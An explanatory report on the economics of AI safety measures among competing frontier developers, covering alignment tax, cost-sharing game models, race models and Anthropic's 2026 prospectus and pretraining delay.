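# How the division of safety costs among rival AI developers affects which safety measures they adopt

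## What AI safety measures cost and what it means to adopt them

AI safety measures are steps a developer takes to keep an AI system from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or the system acting in ways nobody wanted. These measures take computing power, staff, money and time, and some make the product less useful to customers. Several companies are competing to build advanced AI, so each has to consider its own costs and whether its rivals face the same ones. The division of these costs may determine which measures companies adopt and which they endorse without adopting.

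### The developers and their race

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They sell subscriptions to the public and access to their models to other businesses, which pay for each request their software sends. These business customers can easily switch suppliers, and have reason to when a rival's model becomes better at the task they need done. Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 illustrate the pressure this puts on developers. Revenue reached $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed analysis of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) still called this poor growth and linked it to a period when Anthropic's models had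 compared badly with those of its rivals.

Release dates also matter because a company can gain by being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists several ways: the company can patent its methods or keep them secret, tie customers to its product, and get chips, data and researchers before they run short. But latecomers can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules, and some economists think they usually do better. If so, speed is worth less, and companies have less reason to skimp on safety. Companies may also be competing to stay ahead of each other indefinitely rather than to reach a fixed endpoint.

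There is now another argument for speed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails. A company that believes this will expect a month's delay to cost it more than a month of sales.

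### The main safety measures

Company policies and proposals for law mostly draw on the same six kinds of measure:

- Capability tests: trials, usually before release, of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help to make a biological weapon.
- Safeguards against misuse: refusals, filters and account checks that keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them.
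- Alignment work: research and training to make a model reliably do what its developer and users intend.
- Protection of model weights: security around the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Outside audits: examination of a company's models and safety practices by people whom the company does not control.
- Delay: holding back the training or release of a model until the other measures catch up.

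### The alignment tax

"Alignment tax" is the usual name for the extra cost of building or running an AI system safely, compared with the cheapest way of getting the same capability. Much of this cost is not money. *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, also counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance. In one extreme case it describes, there is no tax, so a safe system does everything an unsafe one can and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. In the other, making the system safe destroys all its usefulness, and the choice is between unsafe AI and no AI. Real cases should fall somewhere in between.

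The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) described the idea before it had its name. His *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* compares two imagined projects working towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities), both with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but takes enough care to have better than a one-in-four chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two years more, whichever is less. He based this on comparisons with other engineering rather than on measurements. NASA, for example, has produced almost bug-free code on some projects at a hundred times the cost per line.

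According to Wiktionary, the phrase *alignment tax* first appears in an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: researchers can find methods that lower it, or developers can pay it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page notes that a group of developers might coordinate so that they all pay.

Machine-learning researchers have since given the term a narrower sense that is easier to measure. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

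$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

where θ_pre stands for the model's weights before safety training, θ_safe for the weights after it, and Φ for the score on a set of general tests. A model that drops from 80 points to 77 has paid a tax of 3 points. By this yardstick the tax is sometimes hard to find. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, reported that modest interventions, such as a well-chosen prompt, did not compromise the performance of large models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of later work, found studies that measure different parts of the trade-off, and advised researchers to test safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must cost the other. But a test score leaves out salaries, months of work and lost sales, and a company has to reckon with all of them.

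### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted these wider costs into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from the winter of 2022–23. Most of his examples come from InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions with the help of human ratings.

A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. The first InstructGPT did worse than its predecessor on some standard tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary training text into the process. Leike suggested measuring such losses by how much more computing power the aligned model needs, per task, to match the unaligned model's quality. If it must always write two answers so that the developer can keep the better one, the tax is 100%. For a model that needs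 four tries on a tenth of its tasks, Leike put the tax at 40%, although counting only the extra tries, as in the first case, gives 30%. He thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a market where customers switch easily.

Development taxes cover the researchers, human raters, software and computing power needed to make a model safe. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that sum does not depend on the size of the model, so the same work takes a smaller share of a bigger project's budget. Staff are often the scarcer resource. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment and other safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The move also means giving up whatever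 those people would otherwise have built.

The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having one aligned well enough to release. The wait was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the essay OpenAI could do the job in three by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect this speedup to last, since more capable models will at some point need new techniques, for instance when people can no longer judge the models' work unaided. Delays can also come before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Along with the staff moves, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the weights. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026),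 the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month over weight security, probably the same one, and warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

How much any of these taxes harms a developer depends on what decides the competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks at least nearly as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it arrives at most slightly later. It illustrates the difference with hypothetical futures, not offered as forecasts. In one, AI reaches a level at which it improves itself explosively, and whoever gets there first controls what follows. A system twice as capable and half as expensive loses that race if it takes 100 days longer to build. In another,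 AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, so the cheapest and most capable designs spread and their release dates hardly matter. A six-week delay could lose the race in the first future but would matter little in the second, where a lasting 10% price difference would do more harm. The more a developer expects its models to build their successors, the more its situation will seem to resemble the first future.

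Some AI systems do not compete for customers, and Leike thought they could bear a much higher tax. For example, if using AI to do alignment research would cost a developer 1% of the budget for its next model, a 1,000% tax would raise the cost to only 11% of that budget.

### Measures that pay for themselves

InstructGPT is also the best-known case of a tax below zero. In OpenAI's comparisons, people on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and was given worked examples to help it. Training the model to do what people asked had also made it a better product. Leike added that this result leaves out content restrictions, which can make a product worse. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious limits that hindered some legitimate uses, while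 Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer limits and spread more widely. Leike called this only a correlation, because the products also differed in other ways.

The net cost of a measure is therefore the money, time and performance given up for it, minus the benefits of greater reliability, customer trust and avoided incidents. It can be zero or negative. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which lists "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" among the things that could follow if safety measures fall behind its models. In *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, analysts at the investment research firm Morningstar added legal liability and damaged trust among business customers, and told investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow product releases. Researchers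 also try to reduce what developers give up. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that only adds synthetic text to the data a model would be trained on anyway, with a marginal effect on general ability. It argues that developers are more likely to use techniques that are simple to add and reduce capability only slightly.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe limits to how far the market rewards safety. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Harm to people who are not customers costs the company little unless courts or regulators make it pay. The gap between the harm and what the company pays is widest for the worst outcomes. Nolan noted that Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and other people would bear most of the losses on that scale.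 A measure that prevents everyday errors may well pay for itself, but one that guards only against a rare disaster will look like pure expense in the company's accounts, however much everyone else gains.

### Three degrees of uptake

Adoption of a safety measure has three degrees: announcing it, carrying it out, and keeping it when it becomes costly. Many companies that announce a measure never face that last test, so published policies are weak evidence of which measures companies would keep under pressure.

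In September 2023, for example, Anthropic published a safety policy that included a promise to pause if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, replaced that promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026), a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, grants that Anthropic hid none of this. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that commitments by one company alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety. Anyone who counted policies in 2023 would have recorded the pause as adopted, although Anthropic later dropped it without ever having publicly invoked it.

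The November 2026 delay has got further. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has actually postponed the start of pretraining, and that Amodei said the delay could grow longer if progress by January disappoints. Nobody can yet observe whether the company would hold to the delay while a rival pulled ahead.

These two decisions are hard to explain with a single motive. Kaplan's explanation suggests that Anthropic would accept a pause if its rivals paused too. Yet Anthropic then delayed its own model first and urged the others to follow (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Leike expected companies to resist expensive techniques even without competitors, because a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of waiting loses sales. It is therefore unclear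 whether developers object to the cost of a safety measure itself or to bearing that cost when their rivals do not.

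## Absolute cost and competitive disadvantage

Ice hockey players faced a similar choice in 1969, when most of them played without helmets. That year Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from an opponent's stick, and *Newsweek* reported why players still would not wear helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with that report. Some players were vain, some feared ridicule, and many thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player called it "foolish not to wear a helmet" but went without because everyone else did. He added that if the league made helmets compulsory, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind".

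Later writers have overstated the evidence for this story. A 2005 column in the Taipei Times claimed that players almost always favoured a helmet rule in secret ballots, but Schelling had only a magazine's quotation from one player. Players' statements to reporters were also a poor guide to their behaviour. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling remarked that people who watched Boston's games on television knew he did not. Similarly, a developer that says it would accept a rule binding everyone may not do so in practice.

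Schelling also noticed that a rule can change the cost of a safety measure itself. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing one that his league requires. Something similar could happen with AI models that refuse dangerous requests, if customers blame the company for refusals it chose but blame the law for refusals it requires.

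### Three ways to count a cost

The absolute cost of a measure is what a developer loses by adopting it, whatever its rivals do. The relative cost is the competitive position the developer loses by bearing more of the cost than its rivals do. A common cost is one that every competing developer bears, and it is neutral if it leaves their relative positions unchanged.

Imagine two labs, A and B, in a market worth 100, where each expects revenue of 50 if there is no accident. Each lab that skips a certain safety measure adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would wipe out both labs' revenue. A lab that adopts the measure pays c, whether or not an accident happens. Suppose for now that skipping the measure wins no customers. If neither lab adopts it, the chance of an accident is 20% and each lab expects 80% of 50, or 40. If one adopts it, the chance falls to 10%, so the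 adopter expects 45 − c and the other lab expects 45. If both adopt it, each expects 50 − c.

A lab will adopt the measure alone if the cost c is at most 5, because doing so adds 5 to its expected revenue. A common rule adds 10 to each lab's expected revenue, so both will accept one if c is at most 10. If c is above 10, both will refuse the rule even though it treats them identically.

When a measure costs between 5 and 10, a lab won't adopt it alone but would welcome a rule requiring it, even though no lab in this version loses customers. The lab holds back because half the benefit of its measure goes to a rival that pays nothing. So a company that says it will act only if others do may have no fear of falling behind.

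Competition for customers makes acting alone much harder. If a lab that skips alone takes 20 of the market from the other, and c is 5, the skipper expects 90% of 70, which is 63, while the careful lab expects 90% of 30, less 5, which is 22. The careful lab would have expected 40 if it had also skipped, so it is 18 worse off. It bears an absolute cost of 5 and a relative cost of 18 (the 20 in lost sales, multiplied by the 90% chance of no accident), and gains 5 from the lower risk.

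If m is the amount of the market that a lone skipper wins, a lab adopts alone only when

$$c \le 5 - 0.9m$$

At m = 20 the right-hand side is −13, so a lab would gain from going first only if the measure itself earned it more than 13. Once m exceeds about 5.6, a lab would lose by going first even with a free measure. Under a common rule the limit stays at 10 for any m, because no customers move when both labs adopt. A common rule can remove the relative cost of a measure, but each lab still has to pay the absolute cost.

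### When trust is enough

The version with 20 at stake is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. If B adopts, A gets 63 by skipping and 45 by adopting. If B skips, A gets 40 by skipping and 22 by adopting. Skipping is better by 18 either way, and the same holds for B, so both skip and each gets 40 instead of the 45 each would get if both adopted. Promising to adopt does not help, because each lab gains by breaking its promise.

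In an assurance game, each side wants to cooperate provided it is sure that the other will. The example becomes one if a single careless lab is enough to create the whole 20% risk and skipping wins no customers. That might be the case where thieves need only one badly guarded copy of a dangerous model. With c still at 5, the two games compare as follows:

| Game | Both adopt | Neither adopts | Lone adopter | Lone skipper |
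|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 45 each | 40 each | 22 | 63 |
| Assurance game | 45 each | 40 each | 35 | 40 |

In the assurance game, a lab that expects its rival to adopt gets 45 by adopting and 40 by skipping, so it adopts too. If it expects its rival to skip, it gets only 35 by adopting and still gets 40 by skipping, so it skips. Askell and colleagues represent trust as p, the probability a lab assigns to its rival cooperating. Adopting here brings 45p + 35(1 − p) on average and skipping always brings 40, so a lab adopts once p reaches one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, no value of p is high enough to make a lab adopt.

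Askell and colleagues think five factors make cooperation between AI companies more likely. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs: a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone is careless. They note that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse is not true.

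Schelling made the same distinction for large groups. Some good outcomes last without enforcement once people expect them. People can still get stuck in a worse outcome because each waits for the others to move, but talking may be enough to get them out of it. Other good outcomes require coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. Public statements and inspections could therefore get AI developers to adopt a safety measure in an assurance game, while a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties or rewards.

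A little competition for market share can turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If a lab that skipped the measure while its rival adopted it also won more than 6.25 of the market, it would do better than the 45 it gets by adopting. A measure that labs would keep on trust when they compete little for market share may therefore need enforcement when they compete more.

Repeated interaction can instead encourage cooperation. Askell and colleagues point out that a company that cheats now can expect retaliation later, which can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives the main exception, which is that a side that can eliminate its rival needn't fear retaliation. A developer that expects its models to improve themselves explosively may think it can do this. Formal race models,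 such as the one in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), add a finishing line and a prize to these payoffs.

### More than two labs

With five equal labs in the same market, each expects 20, and a lab that adopts the measure keeps only a fifth of the benefit it creates. The most it would pay to adopt the measure alone falls from 5 to 2, but under a common rule it would still pay up to 10. More competitors therefore widen the range of measures that labs would accept together but refuse separately, even when no customers switch labs.

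A rule can benefit the labs it covers even if it doesn't cover every lab. Schelling used the letter k for the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating when everyone else doesn't. With five labs, a cost of 5 and no customers switching between labs, k is three. If no lab adopts, each expects a payoff of 10. If three adopt, those three expect 11 each and the two outsiders expect 16 each. The outsiders have no reason to adopt, even together, because adopting would cost each of them 5 and bring in only 4. Schelling warned that a coalition can succeed for its members and still leave outsiders who have nothing to gain from forming their own.

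Each member gains 1 from the agreement, but they would have done better without it if each had lost more than 1.25 of its sales to the outsiders.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* studies how many countries can keep up full cooperation when no one can enforce their treaty. It proves, for a simple form of the prisoner's dilemma with many players, that only a "small" number can. Depending on the problem, the limit can be below three countries or at least 200, but a treaty of about 200 countries holds without outside enforcement only when there is little to gain from it. There are few frontier developers, which helps, but their number alone does not determine whether they could police themselves.

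### Unequal costs

In practice, a safety measure seldom costs every developer the same amount. Suppose that in the two-lab example, where a lab that skips the measure alone stands to gain 20 of the market, the measure costs A only 2 but B 12. Neither lab adopts it independently, so each expects a payoff of 40. A rule requiring both to adopt it would give A 48 and B 38. Their combined payoff would rise from 80 to 86, but B would refuse the rule because it would lose 2.

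A side payment, meaning money or another benefit given to a party so that it accepts a burden, can make the rule acceptable to both. Both gain from the rule if A pays B more than 2 but less than 8. A payment of 5 leaves each with 43. Askell and colleagues mention that when cooperation between AI companies would create more total value but leave one of them worse off, it becomes more likely if the companies can redistribute the gains. Schelling found that in larger groups, too, those who benefit least from other people's restraint lose by joining unless they get a share of the value they add by joining.

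The two labs would have more in total if A alone adopted its measure than they do under the rule, because B's measure costs 12 and saves the pair only 10 in expected revenue. Their total would be 88, but A would have only 25 of it and B 63, so B would have to pay A at least 15 in compensation, which reverses the direction of the payment. These figures cover only the labs. If an accident would also harm the public, B's adoption could be worth far more than 12, and exempting the lab with the highest costs would then leave everyone else worse off.

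The arithmetic does not determine where between 2 and 8 the payment should fall. A would like to pay just over 2, B would like to receive just under 8, and each may hold out. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argued that such disputes often block agreements before cheating becomes a concern. In three successive rounds of world trade talks, the main obstacle was disagreement over who would make the concessions. In one round, governments reached the key compromises only in May 1967, when the American negotiators' legal authority was about to expire. In a later round, the United States and the European Community let the deadline pass three times while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

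Fearon's explanation implies that the longer an agreement will last and the more reliably the parties will keep it, the harder they will bargain over its exact terms, because those terms are worth more. Two labs might quickly agree to share the cost of one round of tests, then argue for years over a permanent law that divides the same cost in the same way.

### When position matters in itself

This report has so far assumed that each lab cares only about its own income. Scholars of international relations have argued at length over whether states behave that way or also care how much their rivals gain. Liberal institutionalists held that states can cooperate for mutual benefit and that international institutions help them do so. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, Grieco (1988) defended the realists, who stress that states live without any authority above them. He argued that the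 institutionalists had misunderstood how strongly this discourages cooperation, and noted that one of them, Arthur Stein, openly assumed that actors look to their own returns. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) gives the usual realist claim that states often fail to cooperate because they fear that others will gain more.

Such a fear would narrow the range of side payments that A and B could agree on. Suppose each lab counts every unit its rival gains as half a unit lost to itself. A will then pay no more than 6 and B will accept no less than 4, so the range of acceptable payments shrinks from 2–8 to 4–6. If each lab counts its rival's gain as an equal loss, only a payment of exactly 5 is acceptable, and even that leaves neither lab feeling better off. Concern for relative position makes agreement harder because the gains must be nearly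 equal as well as positive.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, doubted that the dispute was about what states want. His model ties their concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* compares this to how economists treat firms. They assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors, and they explain differences in its behaviour by its situation. A state's situation includes the danger of war. An essay on the website E-IR argues that cooperation is feasible when the expected losses from fighting are large enough to prevent it, and that the prospects for cooperation are bleak when those losses are small.

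Powell's approach suits the two labs well. If a lab loses 20 of the market by acting alone, its own payoff already includes that loss, so adding a dislike of the rival's gains would count it twice. Relative position deserves extra weight only if today's lead brings something that today's revenue doesn't include, such as priority access to scarce chips or a head start in having AI build better AI. Askell and colleagues list an "unwarranted focus on relative gains" among the misconceptions that hinder cooperation between AI companies. Whether the focus is unwarranted depends on how much a lead is worth, which the companies and their critics disagree about.

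The blog post also includes a more radical objection from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, who argues that all gains are relative because whenever two sides divide something, a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. This is true of the labs' customers, but both labs can gain from preventing an accident, since the expected value of the whole market rises from 80 to 100 when both are careful. A safety rule usually affects both the risk of an accident and the division of customers, and developers can agree about preventing the accident while they compete for customers.

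The number of competitors may also change how much relative position matters. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors. This concern matters much less if their original situation was not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. This is probably because a state with many rivals can gain a little less than its partner and still pull ahead of everyone else.

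Snidal's reassuring result does not carry over easily to AI safety, because developers outside an agreement also benefit from a safer industry. In the five-lab example, the three adopters gained 1 each and the two outsiders gained 6 each. An adopter that considered only its own income would be content, but one that subtracted half its rivals' average gain of 3.5 would refuse, because that half exceeds its own gain. The result is more reassuring about a rule that binds every competitor, since no developer can then benefit without contributing.

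Other scholars have disputed the result even for states. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not rely on them. Mosher (2003) argued in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* that the analysis still depended on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states dominate. Frontier AI development has only a handful of leading companies, so it looks more like that case than like one with many competitors.

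### Whether an equal cost is neutral

A cost that leaves the labs' relative positions unchanged is neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. Suppose each lab would have 40 without a rule, and the safety measure is worth 10 to each before costs. If it costs both labs 12, their relative positions do not change, but both refuse because each would be worse off. If it costs A 2 and B 5, A gains 8 and B gains 5. B then accepts unless it treats each unit of A's gain as a loss to itself of more than five-eighths of a unit.

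Neutrality still matters where rivals watch each other closely, but equal costs do not achieve it when labs differ in size. Suppose that, unlike the identical labs in the examples above, A has 80 of the market and B has 20, and no customers move. Without the safety measure, they expect 64 and 16. A rule that costs each lab 5 leaves A with 75 and B with 15, so A gains 11 and B loses 1. The ratio between them also widens, from 4 to 1 to 5 to 1. Much safety work favours larger labs in this way, since Leike found that most of the development cost does not depend on the size of the model.

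A charge of 10% of revenue would keep the ratio at 4 to 1 and leave both labs better off, A by 8 and B by 2. A would still prefer the flat sum, and B would prefer the percentage. In choosing what to equalise, the labs are therefore also bargaining over how much each pays, as Fearon described.

Suppose lab A has 100 units of computing power and lab B has 20, and a rule makes each spend 10% of its supply on safety tests. They keep 90 and 18. If a model improves by the same amount with every doubling of computing power, both labs lose the same amount of performance and the gap between them does not change. If the rule instead took 10 units from each, A would lose about a seventh of a doubling and B a whole one. But an equal percentage preserves the gap only while both labs keep enough computing power to train a competitive model. If that takes at least 19 units, the 10% rule prevents B from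 training one and only slows A.

A delay of the same length for every lab can still affect them unequally. If A is ready to release a model today and B will be ready in two months, a rule that makes each wait three months after finishing preserves A's lead. A law that stops all work beyond A's present level for three months from today erases that lead, because B can keep working until it reaches the same level, and both labs then resume from there. Even where the lead survives, the wait costs labs different amounts. A lab with four times the sales may give up four times the revenue from a new model, while a smaller one that depends on its next release for cash may not last three months.

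## What race models predict when one developer pays and when all pay

The two labs in these examples compete for customers indefinitely. Race models instead assume that one team will finish first and take a prize, so a team that falls behind may get nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work keeps returning to.

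### Skimping on safety to finish first

Each team in the model has some ability c at building AI and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team that cuts its safety from 0.8 to 0.7 raises its score by 0.1, but if it wins, the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 30%.

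A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 1, the team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

Suppose n teams have abilities spread evenly between 0 and μ, and no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. All of them choose the same s. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. Against this, it loses ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

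$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 50%, while five teams choose 20%. A team with many rivals will probably not win, so the danger of its own AI counts for less in its decision.

In this model, safety disadvantages a team only relative to its rivals. A rule that required s = 1 of every team would take 1 off every score, leave the same team in front and remove the risk of disaster, and no team would be worse off. Common rules are therefore bound to look good in the model. We cannot use it to predict whether developers would accept a rule that takes money or time from all of them.

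Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2, so that the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| Whose abilities each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% |
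| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When abilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its own safety below the leader's by more than that lead. At e = 1 it will cut its safety to zero if necessary to do so, so the leader stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3 it chooses 30% safety, and if two teams are almost level, the winner takes almost no precautions.

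In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced much of this result to the assumption that the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. If luck also affects who wins, cutting corners is less certain to help a team win. Public information is then often safer than private information, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. The draft also considers the case where the losers' systems can do harm, whereas in the original model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. This change raised the risk, partly because each team could leave the safety work to the others.

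A smaller prize also makes teams more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner donates half, and every team values donated money 60% as much as money it keeps, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.3 then chooses 48% safety instead of 30%. Firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous.

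### The price of one more month

Waiting has a downside even when every lab waits. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) separates that downside from the competitive disadvantage of waiting alone. Gan models three labs going through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, each lab puts 50% into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

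A catastrophe at any one of the three labs would wipe out the value of all three. Gan measures this danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Adding up the monthly hazards gives the cumulative hazard. At 1% a month it reaches 0.12 after twelve months, which makes the chance of a catastrophe in that year about 11%. If the labs go at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe over the whole period is 75%.

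Delay helps in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A year of research at the full-speed rate reduces the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If research did not reduce the hazard, a slower takeoff would only expose the labs to danger for longer, and they would not slow down, either alone or together.

Gan then asks how much hazard one more month of delay must remove, across the whole industry, before a lab will accept the delay. He calls this amount the hurdle.

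Under a common rule, all the labs finish a month later, so their chances of winning the prize do not change. The delay lowers each lab's expected value by 0.25%, because Gan discounts later income at 3% a year. The labs accept the delay if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025 (0.25 percentage points).

A lab that waits alone gives up the same 0.25% but makes only its own models safer, and these carry a third of the industry's hazard. The month would have to be three times as valuable to justify the wait, so the lab's hurdle is 0.75% even without a contest for a prize. The lab that paid for a safety measure while its rival got half the benefit faced the same problem.

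The contest adds much more. If the labs finish at dates T₁, T₂ and T₃, counted in months, the first lab's chance of the prize is

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{-\kappa T_1}}{e^{-\kappa T_1} + e^{-\kappa T_2} + e^{-\kappa T_3}}$$

where κ measures how much an early arrival matters. Gan sets it at 0.075. If three labs are level and one of them takes three months longer, its term in the formula shrinks to about 0.80 of each rival's term. Its chance of the prize drops from 33% to 0.80/2.80, or about 29%. If all three take the extra months, every term shrinks by the same factor and each lab still has a 33% chance.

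The prize is worth half of the industry's total value, and the labs share the other half equally whoever wins. Losing almost 5 percentage points of its chance at the prize, the relative cost of the delay, reduces the lab's expected value by about 7%. The three months of waiting, the absolute cost, reduce it by only about 0.75%. The relative cost is more than nine times the absolute cost, before counting any gain in safety.

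A one-month delay loses a lab 2.75%, of which 2.5% comes from its lower chance of winning and 0.25% from waiting. A lab that delays alone removes only a third of the hazard that all the labs would remove by delaying together. In the race, it therefore accepts the delay only if a joint delay would remove at least three times 2.75%, which Gan rounds to 8.3%. Under a common rule, labs would accept a delay that removes one thirty-third as much hazard.

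The hurdles lead to very different speeds:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs with no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule that would be best for the labs nearly stops capability research and takes more than four extra years. If the labs will accept only one extra year, the risk stays close to one half. A common rule can therefore achieve little if the labs will not accept a longer delay, even one that applies to all of them.

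### How much depends on the inputs

Gan calls the inputs illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the contest sensitivity of 0.075 so that racing labs would put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research, as the example assumed. The 8.3% hurdle follows from that choice, so it is not evidence that competition between real labs is this fierce.

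Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each lab already had to account for the danger its research poses to the whole industry, removing the contest would close only 39%. The order matters because the effects of the contest and the uncounted danger multiply. Gan's average over both orders is 65%.

Gan also ran the model with a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and the racing hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle. The contest accounts for 44% of the gap on average. Gan had to refit the contest sensitivity, and his equation gives about one eighth of the former value. A lab that took three months longer than its two rivals would then have about a 32.7% chance of the prize, down from 33.3%. The penalty for going first is severe in the main case largely because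 labs that race at 50% despite a 75% risk of ruin must have a strong reason to do so.

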